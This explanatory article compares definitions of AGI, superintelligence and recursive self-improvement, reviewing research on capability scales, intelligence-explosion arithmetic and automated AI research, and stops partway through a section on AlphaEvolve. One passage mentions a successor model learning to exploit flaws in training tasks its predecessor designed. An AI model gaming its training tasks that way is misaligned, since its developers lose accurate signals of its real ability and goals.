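# AGI, superintelligence and recursive self-improvement: how they differ, and whether faster code can reach human-level intelligence

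## What counts as AGI, and what counts as superintelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence (ASI, for artificial superintelligence) is an AI system far above human capability across virtually all domains. Both are levels of capability, whereas recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems help produce better AI systems, which then help produce better ones still. The three ideas have been linked since 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would redesign itself repeatedly, each version more capable than the last. Journalists still discuss them together. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* presents AGI as one possible missing piece between today's self-revising software and superintelligence.

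In 2026 the emphasis shifted from how capable AI is to how it might improve itself. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had made AGI the focus of its mission in its 2018 charter. When its chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles in 2026, heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) summed up the change as less AGI and more talk of power. OpenAI's *built for broad benefit* predicts that AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress within a few years. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, reported that Claude was writing 80 percent of the company's code as of May 2026. The phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) took off on social media, and the education company DeepLearning.AI published an article titled *RSI Is the New AGI*.

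Using "recursive self-improvement" interchangeably with "AGI" or "superintelligence" hides the difference between how an AI is developed and how intelligent it is. A company can truthfully say that AI writes most of its code even if its AI hasn't reached any particular level of intelligence, and a system could in principle reach human level with people doing all of the design. Readers need to know where the levels lie to tell which claim someone is making, but the people who define those levels disagree widely.

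### Models, code and compute

A present-day AI model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text or images as numbers and produces a prediction. The function's adjustable numbers, called weights, determine how it behaves, and a large model has billions of them. In a training run, computers repeatedly feed the model examples, measure the error in its outputs, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce that error. This often takes weeks. Developers normally freeze the weights afterwards, so the model does not change from one conversation to the next. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train and run a model, which researchers usually count in arithmetic operations.

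An algorithm is a method that specifies what to calculate and in what order. Code is the text in a programming language that makes a machine carry out the method. Two programmers can write the same algorithm in different code, and one version can run ten times as fast as the other, but both will produce the same model from the same training data, apart from rounding errors.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with known correct outputs that anyone can use to score a system. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) credits benchmarks with much of the field's progress because they are reproducible and cheap to run. He also warns that people who optimise for a single score tend to take shortcuts in everything the score leaves out. The same warning applies to definitions of AGI, since each is in effect a choice of what to score.

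### What the definitions of AGI measure

The most commercially influential definition comes from OpenAI, whose charter uses AGI to mean "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Wages measure the value of work, so the definition can be applied without settling what intelligence is. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) review nine definitions in *Position: Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper. They approve of the charter's exclusive focus on performance but find two faults in its definition. Some abilities that people count as intelligence, such as artistic creativity, have no well-defined economic value. Also, a system earns money only when somebody uses it, so law or public resistance could keep a fully capable system from qualifying.

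Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, add that a narrow product can earn billions without being intelligent, as the iPhone has. They are criticising a cruder version of the charter's test, reportedly considered by OpenAI and Microsoft, which defines AGI as an AI that can generate 100 billion dollars in profit. The charter's wording is also unclear about whether "humans" means typical workers or the best ones, and whether physical labour counts. Morris and colleagues take OpenAI's closure of its robotics division in 2021 as a sign that physical labour does not count.

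Their own proposal is a grid that rates a system on performance, or how well it does a task compared with people, and generality, or the range of tasks it can do at that level. An "Emerging" system does as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A "Competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. To earn a general rating, a system must reach the threshold on most non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill or noticing when to ask for help.

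Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) point out in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, is Virtuoso Narrow AI on this grid. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of September 2023 as Emerging AGI, judging them competent at short essays and simple code but weaker at mathematics and factual accuracy. They regard Competent AGI, which no public system had then reached, as the best match for most earlier ideas of AGI, but they place OpenAI's charter definition two levels higher, at Virtuoso. Two people can therefore agree on all of a system's test scores and still disagree about whether it is AGI, because one compares it with the median practitioner and the other with the top one percent.

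Placing a system on the grid takes considerable judgement. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, reports Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection that the grid classes systems only as narrow or general, with no category for one that masters, say, a third of what people do. They use five grades of breadth instead. Morris and colleagues concede that an unambiguous rating would need a standard set of tasks, which did not exist in 2023. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the levels, existing tests still miss part of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance.

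Hendrycks and colleagues do supply a list of tasks. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take ten domains from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the model of human cognition behind most modern IQ tests, which sorts mental abilities into broad groups and narrower abilities within them. They weight the domains equally and adapt tests that psychologists use on people. A score of 100 percent means AGI. They tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025, which newer models have since overtaken.

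| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The total rose by 30 points in about two years, and a third of the gain came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. Long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from new experience, stayed at zero. Hendrycks and colleagues call this profile "jagged" and compare it to an engine whose power is limited by its weakest part. They also give no credit for workarounds, such as pasting a whole codebase into a model's prompt so that it appears to remember the project. They argue that this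 uses working memory to make up for missing long-term memory, and that it fails on tasks with days or weeks of accumulated context.

Adding up the ten scores lets strength in one domain offset failure in another. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90 percent with nothing in memory storage, and that its total would hide a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead uses a generalised mean, which raises each score to a power $p$, averages the results and takes the $p$-th root. With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, low scores pull the result down more, and at $p = 0$, the geometric mean, a single zero makes the whole score zero. GPT-5's 57 percent would become zero on a plain geometric mean. The ordinary average shows how much of the human range a model covers, while the geometric mean shows whether it has a disabling gap.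 *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares families of AGI definitions, makes the related point that psychologists did not develop the underlying theory to certify machines. It says that the weights and the pass mark are choices made for AI, and that the people who make them should disclose them.

Chollet, a Google researcher when he wrote his paper, thinks all such scores measure the wrong thing. A developer with unlimited training data, or one who can build in unlimited knowledge beforehand, can get a system to any level of skill at a chosen task, and the score won't show whether the system could handle a task nobody had prepared it for. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used some general ability to learn it. A chess program may play well without any such ability, because its strength came from its programmers' intelligence.

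He therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. Roughly, this is how much skill a system gains over a given range of tasks per unit of built-in knowledge and experience, adjusted for how much those tasks differ from what it has already met. If two systems start with the same built-in knowledge and learn to play a new game equally well, the one that needed fewer practice games counts as more intelligent. To test for this he designed a set of abstract puzzles called ARC, whose later versions have become a widely watched benchmark. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence reduces to it. That doubt seems fair, because the measure alone could rank a quick learner that knows almost nothing above a slow one that can already do most jobs, and an employer or a government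 would care a great deal about the slow one.

### A scale with no mark for human level

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to do without people as the yardstick. Their informal starting point is that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and they turn that into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

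Here $\pi$ is the agent, which can be any rule that picks the next action based on what has happened so far. An environment, $\mu$, takes each action and returns an observation and a reward. The rewards alone define the agent's goal. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments in which the total cannot exceed 1, which keeps every term finite. $E$ is the infinite set of all such environments that a computer could in principle simulate.

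Because the set is infinite, the environments cannot all have equal weight. Each environment is weighted by $2^{-K(\mu)}$, where $K(\mu)$ is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a long random string has no description much shorter than itself. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Under this weighting, an agent that prefers simple explanations will do well on average. The sum $\Upsilon$ (capital upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

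A toy version with three environments shows how the sum favours breadth. If their complexities are 3, 5 and 10 bits, their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1024. A specialist that earns full reward in the most complex environment and nothing elsewhere scores 1/1024, about 0.001. An all-rounder that earns half the reward in each of the two simpler environments, and nothing in the third, scores 1/16 plus 1/64, about 0.078, or eighty times as much. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward, because that program can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment, while Deep Blue can only play chess.

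The result is a single real number. An agent that acts at random scores near the bottom. AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected reward, given its experience and the weights above, scores highest, but no computer could run it. Other agents can fall anywhere between, and the formula marks no threshold along the way. It also doesn't use human performance. Legg and Hutter do not know what a person would score, and they wonder whether it might be unimpressive beside some learning algorithms, given how much of the brain specialises in handling signals from human senses. Anyone who wants to define AGI as a point on this scale must first estimate where people fall and then decide which people to use, and the formula gives no reason to prefer the median person to the best one.

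The measure has serious limits in practice. No program can compute $K$ exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, concede that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. The scores also depend on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language used to measure program length, and changing the language can reverse the ranking of two agents. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decision-making in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. These objections concern how agents are ranked, but any other set of weights would still produce a sliding scale rather than a threshold.

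### Where superintelligence begins

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives the standard definition of superintelligence, which Hendrycks and colleagues adopt, as an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. "Virtually all" excludes a program that is unbeatable at only one game. The definition doesn't specify how much better the AI must be, or whether the comparison is with one person or with many people working together. The second gap is larger, because laboratories and companies routinely do things that no individual could.

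*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, among others, closes that gap by choosing the harder comparison. It sets a modest bar for AGI, roughly median human performance on most cognitive tasks, and equates this with Competent AGI on the grid of Morris and colleagues. (The match is loose, because the grid compares a system with the median of people who have the relevant skill, and the median person cannot write software or prove a theorem.) An ASI must outperform large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. As an example, the report imagines tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. The system has to beat that group reliably, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. With 20,000 experts, the human side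 would put in 200,000 person-years, and the machine would have to do better within a year.

The definition fixes human technology at 2010 because the standard would otherwise rise as human tools improve. A large enough group with modern computers could even build a superintelligence first and give it the problem, so no system could ever outperform the group. Genewein and colleagues consider another test, on which a system counts as superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it makes no difference to its performance. They set it aside, partly because it could put the bar much higher still. Readers might also conclude from it that people would be obsolete, although someone would still have to direct the system towards results that humans find worthwhile.

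The definitions disagree about systems between these markers. A system that performed at expert level in every field, but no higher, would be Expert AGI under Morris and colleagues' definitions. Genewein and colleagues say it would arguably be a form of superintelligence, presumably because no living person is an expert in everything, and they place it between their own AGI and ASI. A system at the top level of Morris and colleagues' grid outperforms every individual at most tasks, but it may still fall short of Genewein and colleagues' ASI because it need not outperform a research field. Genewein and colleagues treat the Legg–Hutter scale as background and argue that on a continuum they need only a large difference between AGI and ASI, with no exact value for either. They also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks, since current models already are in many respects. Its strong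 abilities will be far above the human median by the time its weak ones reach it.

### One system, several verdicts

An AI system could plausibly write software and prove theorems better than almost any specialist, do most other desk work about as well as a skilled adult, and yet learn little after training. Genewein and colleagues list AI runs that constructed a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, a result they attribute to OpenAI, and that translated the 500,000-line codebase of Bun, a programming tool, into another programming language in under two weeks. But both models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested scored zero for storing new memories.

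The system probably falls short of the definition in OpenAI's charter. It does most desk work as well as a skilled adult, but the charter requires outperforming people, and software and mathematics are a small part of paid work. Its poor learning counts against it only if the results suffer. If stored notes and long prompts let it complete a month-long job, the job counts in full. Someone could also argue that software written by the system would take over other kinds of work, but the charter does not specify whether that work would count as the system's own.

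On the grid, the system earns a high narrow rating in two fields, and its general rating depends on how one reads the rules. It reaches the median of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, which is the published threshold for Competent AGI. But Morris and colleagues also call the ability to learn new tasks a key prerequisite for generality, and on a strict reading, the system is therefore only Emerging AGI. On a lenient reading, learning from examples in the prompt within a single session could be enough. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig of Google made a similar argument in 2023 when they declared that the best language models were already AGI, and Morris and colleagues replied that such breadth also needs reliable performance.

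The system would clearly fall short of AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition. If it stores nothing new, it can score at most 90 percent. Its superhuman mathematics earns 10 points, the same as excellent mathematics would, and its programming earns none directly because programming is not one of the ten domains.

Chollet would ask how much data the system needed to acquire the skill. If it learned to program from more code than a person could read in many lifetimes, its programming is weak evidence of intelligence, and a frozen model that learns little afterwards does badly on his measure. But it is unclear what should count as "the system". Genewein and colleagues observe that AIXI is itself a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a model's architecture and training procedure together, rather than with the trained model they produce. The same reasoning applies to Chollet's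 measure. A training procedure certainly acquires skills, though it needs a great deal of data to do so.

The Legg–Hutter formula would give the system a score but wouldn't settle whether it counts as AGI. The score would surely be well above Deep Blue's, but the system would miss out on reward in every environment whose rules take longer to work out than it can remember. Superintelligence is easier to rule out. The system stands out in only two fields, not virtually all domains, and is ordinary in the rest, so it meets neither Bostrom's definition nor the stricter one.

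None of these verdicts depended on who built the system or how. Morris and colleagues make this a principle, "Focus on Capabilities, not Processes", by which they chiefly mean that an AGI need not think as people do or be conscious. Legg and Hutter likewise place no limits on an agent's internal workings. Mark Gubrud, who coined the term in a 1997 article on military technology, did consider internal workings. He had in mind systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, though this still describes a finished system. Chollet's measure comes closest to an exception, since it takes account of the data and built-in knowledge behind a skill. But it gives the same score whether a researcher had a new idea about how machines learn, an engineer made old code run faster, or another AI did either job.

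Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI, superintelligence and an AI that can carry out AI research without human help separately, and they note that some strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before or after AGI. A definition can't settle whether human-level intelligence requires new ideas or could be reached with faster code. A system that reached Competent AGI by running a decades-old method at enormous speed would qualify as fully as one based on a new discovery. Whether the first kind of system is possible depends on what speed can achieve and on where past progress came from.

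## How does recursive self-improvement differ from AGI and superintelligence?

In I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), superintelligence comes before recursive self-improvement. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design still better ones. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

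On this account, RSI starts only once a superintelligence exists to do it, so people have to build the first one themselves. Good thought they would need to understand more about the brain, or human thought, or both. He drew on a theory of how assemblies of brain cells hold meaning and memories.

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), by the AI risk theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, includes a section on "seed AI", a term that LessWrong's community encyclopaedia entry *Seed AI* credits to him. A seed AI is an AGI that starts the process of recursive self-improvement. It doesn't have to outclass its designers at first, because it gains most of its intelligence by improving itself. The Alignment Forum's entry on recursive self-improvement adds that the system must get better at making improvements, so that each step yields more than the last. Human history doesn't meet that standard, because people have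 accumulated knowledge for fifty thousand years with much the same brains. Today's leading models are neural networks, which the entry predicts will have a harder time improving themselves because nobody designed them for it.

Yudkowsky expected a working seed AI to improve abruptly, while the economist Robin Hanson expected a slow accumulation of small improvements. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) is a book-length record of their disagreement. Both meant something more drastic than a chatbot that helps its developers write code. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy still treated the subject as software that improves itself. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys the types of such software and their computational limits.

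By 2026 people were using the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) much more loosely. On his weblog, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) uses it for AI systems that "help train their successors". In the newsletter *Import AI 462*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) describes a much more capable kind of system, one smart enough to design its own successors autonomously. In *RSI for AI*, billshope1 complains that some people apply the term to code autocompletion while others treat it as a synonym for superintelligence. billshope1 reserves it for AI systems that can think up, build, test and deploy improvements without human involvement.

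### Replacing the researchers or rewriting the mind

A forum post titled *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* distinguishes "easy RSI" from "hard RSI", which people mix up. In easy RSI, AI systems replace human AI researchers and build other, better AI systems. In hard RSI, a system changes its own design while keeping exactly the same memories and goals. GPT-5 training GPT-6 from scratch would be easy RSI. GPT-5 making itself more efficient without losing anything its weights contain would be hard RSI, which, according to the post, neural networks probably can't do at all.

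In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Simon Lermen argues that the term should apply only to the hard kind, which Yudkowsky described in 2008 as an AI rewriting the algorithm it was thinking with. Such a system might detect that its working memory was too small for research and enlarge it. A present-day model may detect the same problem, but it can't fix it directly because its own weights are as opaque to it as they are to people. It would have to curate data, adjust settings and run experiments as human researchers do.

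Yudkowsky argued that a system with full insight into itself would almost certainly improve very fast. Lermen argues that automated research, by contrast, has slower feedback and can go wrong between generations, for example if a new model learns to exploit flaws in the training tasks that its less capable predecessor designed. A mind that understands how it encodes its preferences might also preserve them through a rewrite, whereas a model that trains a successor faces the same difficulty people have in giving an AI the goals they intend. Lermen still expects automated research to speed up AI development substantially, and says it may eventually lead to the hard kind of self-improvement, perhaps by discovering designs that are easier to interpret.

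Replies to the forum post dispute that there are two separate kinds of recursive self-improvement. One commenter sees a continuum and considers Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, an early and partial form because it writes most of its own code. A continuum seems to describe accurately how much work people still do, but it doesn't remove Lermen's distinction, because a company could dismiss every human researcher without giving any model insight into its own weights.

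Under the criterion in *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, each system must help build a successor that is better at making improvements, and this must continue from one generation to the next. A successor is better if it needs less work for an advance of similar size or gets further on the same resources. The criterion does not concern human involvement or self-insight. Suppose one generation needs 100 units of computation to find an improvement, and the next needs 150 to find a similar one but has ten times as many machines. The second improvement arrives in less than a sixth of the time, but the criterion is not met, because the speedup comes from extra hardware and the successor is worse at finding improvements.

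These definitions give different verdicts on a company whose AI writes most of its code while people choose, test and review the results:

| What counts as RSI | Source | Does the company qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems help train their successors | Willison | Yes |
| Successors make comparable improvements with less work | Sunehag | Unknown until somebody measures the work |
| AI researchers replace human ones | *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* | No |
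| The whole loop runs without a human | billshope1 | No |
| A system rewrites the algorithm it is running on | Lermen | No |

### A loop need not accelerate, and acceleration need not explode

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) avoid the term RSI where they can. They observe that some writers apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would include nearly every technology since the dawn of humanity. They separate four ideas instead. A feedback loop exists whenever today's output becomes tomorrow's input, as when engineers design new chips on computers that run on old ones. R&D automatability means AI can make technological improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at the same cost. Self-sustaining acceleration means AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in outside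 inputs such as labour or training compute. An intelligence explosion, in their strict sense, means capability goes to infinity in finite time.

Simple arithmetic shows how much the last two differ. Suppose each generation of AI builds a successor twice as capable, on a fixed supply of computers, and the first generation takes a year to do it.

- If each later generation takes twice as long as the one before, the loop keeps running and progress slows down.
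- If every generation takes a year, growth is exponential and never speeds up.
- If the generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and so on, progress accelerates indefinitely, but the total time also grows without limit. Capability is finite on every date.
- If they take 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of a year, the times add up to two years, by which date there have been infinitely many generations.

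AI builds better AI in all of these cases, but only the last is an explosion. No physical system could complete infinitely many generations, so in practice people use "explosion" for any very fast rise. Good inferred that a machine able to design better machines would lead to an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues object that this doesn't follow if ideas get harder to find or if the self-improvement loop has to wait for something AI can't supply.

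### Three routes for the loop

People usually picture RSI as an AI editing code. Genewein and colleagues describe two other routes and compare all three with the ways humans became more capable.

Their first route, "genetic" RSI, works through code and designs, including model architectures, training methods, chips and even manufacturing processes. These are compared to genes because they determine how intelligent a system could become with ideal data and enough compute, and how efficiently it turns both into ability. Humans have barely been able to change their own genes, but an AI's designs can be changed quickly and in detail, so this route might matter far more for machines than it has for people.

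"Memetic" RSI works through data, as human culture does. A model uses computation to produce a proof, a software tool or a long chain of reasoning, and later models learn from the result or look it up instead of repeating the computation. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, is a clear example. A neural network suggests promising moves, a search through possible continuations improves on those suggestions, and the network then trains on the improved moves. The improved network then guides a better search, which produces better training data. AlphaZero reached superhuman play this way with no change to its design.

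"Cooperative" RSI comes from specialisation. Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had spent his days farming, however many physics books he owned. A group that divides its labour frees up resources that it can reinvest in growth and further specialisation. Genewein and colleagues are unsure how much this will matter for AI. Groups of AI agents today mostly gain by working in parallel, and their specialisation often amounts to little more than different prompts for the same model.

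A system can improve through the data or cooperation route without any change to its code. Even on the first route, making the same computation run faster is only one of many changes an AI might make. Evidence that RSI works is therefore not necessarily evidence that AI can reach human level through faster code.

### RSI without AGI

Recursive self-improvement could occur in a system that excels at shortening training runs, cleaning data and choosing settings for the next model, but can't learn an office job or follow a long negotiation. In one of their models, Cunningham and colleagues split AI capability into a narrow part, which helps to improve algorithms, and a broad part, which affects the wider economy. Only the narrow part feeds back into research. Algorithms could therefore improve at a growing pace while performance at most other work lagged, perhaps because that work lacks suitable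 training data. Cunningham and colleagues admit that the clean split is a strong simplification, since progress on optimisation could spill over into other fields.

Partial evidence for this case already exists. AlphaZero ran a complete self-improvement loop within board games, but this did not bring it closer to AGI. For years, engineers have also used automated search to choose the architecture and settings of neural networks, which Genewein and colleagues count as weak forms of recursive improvement.

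Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports on a November 2026 assessment of Anthropic by METR, which evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that the company's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they would have in two at the earlier pace, and attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. It attached "substantial uncertainty" to this. Anthropic commissioned the work and redacted the most useful evidence, so outsiders can't check the figure. If it is roughly right, AI can speed up its own development considerably while people still run the research. The estimate can't show that a narrow system could do that research without them.

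### AGI without RSI

A human-level system might be too expensive to use for research. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes this as one of three scenarios, though not the one Yudkowsky's arguments favour. In this scenario, engineers build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann. But earlier scientists have already made the easy discoveries, and millions of such AIs would achieve only slightly more than one. Human researchers cost less, so nobody builds many of the AIs, and life goes on much as before.

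The AI researcher J. S. Hall also points out that if humans can, given enough time, create a mind equal to their own, that mind could create another equal mind. But it doesn't follow that either could create a better one, so the chain might continue indefinitely at the same level. People can also prevent the loop by choice. Cunningham and colleagues note that regulation or slow adoption could keep humans in research jobs that AI could do.

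No system has clearly met the stricter definitions of AGI, so there is no example of an AGI without RSI. Such an AGI is conceivable, but high cost alone would probably not prevent RSI for long. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of running a fixed AI workload falls by a factor of at least four a year. At that rate, an artificial researcher that needed a billion dollars of compute a year would need about 250,000 dollars a year after six years and about 15,000 after eight. They also argue that an AGI no better than people at AI research could still speed up that research, because its owners could run more copies at higher speed.

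Research by a human-level system could remain slow even after the system becomes cheap to run. A thousand copies of a researcher can't make a training experiment finish sooner if they have to share the same computers, and factories still have to make new chips. Either limit could leave the system contributing much less than one would expect from the number of copies, though it would still contribute something.

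### Superintelligence without RSI

In Good's scenario, people build the ultraintelligent machine before it improves anything. Genewein and colleagues describe three ways to get from AGI to ASI that don't depend on a self-improving loop.

Developers could simply scale up the computation used for AI. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computation per dollar grows about 1.5 times a year and spending on AI hardware about 2.5 times. If both trends held for a decade, the world would have more than 500,000 times as much AI computation, before counting any improvement in algorithms. Developers could then run millions of human-level systems, each working far faster than a human mind. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that these systems together would not amount to superintelligence, even though each would still be at human level, but they are less sure that anyone could sustain the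 growth for long enough.

Human researchers could also find a new paradigm, such as a way of learning that needs much less data, or chips that work more like neurons. The paper describes this kind of change as nearly impossible to forecast.

Their remaining pathway is a collective, such as a fully automated company. The company might solve problems that none of its AI workers could solve alone, much as a research institute tackles problems too large for any one scientist. Its AI chief executive could in some sense talk to every employee, which no human executive can do, so the company would need fewer layers of management.

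Collectives have the most evidence behind them. Sunehag recounts OpenAI's report that roughly 10,000 agents produced its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations in 88 hours, exchanging 2.7 million messages. Thousands of agents working together can evidently achieve much more than people get from a single chatbot. But proving one theorem falls far short of outperforming large groups of experts at virtually everything, and copies of one model may lack the variety that makes human groups effective.

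Under the loosest definition of RSI, superintelligence without any RSI has become hard to imagine, because AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones and would have to stop. Genewein and colleagues expect progress on several pathways at once, each helping the others. Superintelligence without RSI is a real possibility only if RSI is defined more strictly, to mean that AI research runs without people or that the loop accounts for most of the gain.

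### RSI that levels off below AGI

A self-improvement loop can also stall before it reaches human level. Yudkowsky gives this argument a simple mathematical form, again as a position others might hold. Suppose an AI that puts $w$ units of mental work into improving itself gets back only $\log(w)$ units. With a million units of work and logarithms to base ten, the first round returns 6. If the AI adds those 6 units to its next million, the second round returns about 6.0000026. The AI is reinvesting its gains, but they barely increase the next return.

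Uneven help from AI can have a similar effect. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI improves one part of model training but not another. If each part accounts for half the cost and AI makes the first one free, the total falls by half and then stops falling. Some parts can also improve only so much. A kernel, the small program that performs a model's basic arithmetic on a chip, can at most double in speed if it already runs at half the chip's maximum.

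Small loops have stalled in practice. Genewein and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained repeatedly on their own unfiltered output levelled off or got worse. AlphaZero avoids this because the rules of the game determine who has won. Outside games and similar domains, a loop needs another reliable way to distinguish improvements from mistakes, and Genewein and colleagues consider the lack of one among the most plausible practical barriers to RSI.

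Nathan Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, applies a milder version of this view to the whole industry, arguing that self-improvement is real but doesn't lead to a fast takeoff. Neither the stalled experiments nor the arithmetic can show where the larger loop would level off, which could be below human level or far above it. Genewein and colleagues say nobody knows when the frictions will dominate.

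### Is AI research narrow enough to automate first?

Whether RSI can arrive well before AGI depends on what AI research requires. If the research is mostly programming and measurement, a specialised system could take it over early. But if it requires the full range of human judgement, a system that could do it without people would already be close to AGI, and narrower systems could automate only part of it.

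Much of the work does have answers that a computer can check, such as whether a program runs faster or a model makes fewer errors on test data. Developers now use such answers to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts many problems, a program marks the answers, and further training makes the kinds of text that led to correct answers more likely. Salvaggio credits this method with many of the recent gains in coding and mathematics. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, argues that AI systems increasingly write the tests and check the code as well, and can already automate a major component of AI research and development. Cunningham and colleagues add that computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks.

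The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's forecast of November 2026 follows the same order. According to Salvaggio, Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of months and the best experts in every field by 2030 or earlier. On that view, AI first excels at AI research, which then helps it match experts in other fields.

Salvaggio doubts that success on checkable tasks will carry over to the rest of a researcher's job. He points to a study in which AI agents worked on the questions behind unpublished machine-learning papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but did badly at the research. They persisted with approaches that had plainly failed, and the study concluded that agents can't learn through small, measurable steps which hypotheses to consider or when to start again. The study tested particular models, so its findings may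 not apply to later ones, but it identifies skills that automatic marking doesn't obviously teach.

Part of this disagreement comes from treating AI research as one task. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and less where it takes many, as in designing a new architecture. Automating only the work that is easy to check could still matter a great deal. In a review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's argument because it left out the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automates it.

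Removing people altogether is harder, but it may not require general intelligence. Many scientists have excellent judgement in their own field but would make poor lawyers or managers, and a machine might likewise acquire good research judgement without many other abilities. It would then need a way to tell whether a new model was more generally intelligent or had only improved at the tests. Up to human level, people can do much of this checking by setting new models tasks that humans already know how to do and mark. Beyond that level, as Genewein and colleagues point out, nobody yet has a method of scoring general ability that works quickly and at large scale.

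## How much capability does faster code buy?

AI systems have become very good at speeding up programs, a part of AI research where a computer can check the results automatically. One system made a small training program run about fifty times as fast. The value of such a gain for reaching human-level AI depends on how much of a real training run it covers and what developers can do with the computation they save.

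### Two meanings of "code optimisation"

Strictly speaking, code optimisation means making the same computation run faster or use fewer resources. People also use the term for searching through possible programs for one that scores better, even if it computes something different. "Program search" is a clearer name for that. A new program is an optimisation in the strict sense if the old one would have produced the same result given more time.

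Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that does both. Two of Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, the faster model for breadth and the more powerful one for depth. Automatic evaluators run and score each new version, and a database stores the results. An evolutionary algorithm then picks which stored programs to give the models next, so later proposals build on earlier successes.

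One of these successes was in matrix multiplication, the operation on grids of numbers that accounts for most of a neural network's arithmetic. A chip's fastest memory holds only a small piece of a large grid, so the code has to divide the job into blocks, and poorly chosen blocks leave the chip idle while data loads. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the work. The multiplication still gives the same answer, so this was strict optimisation.

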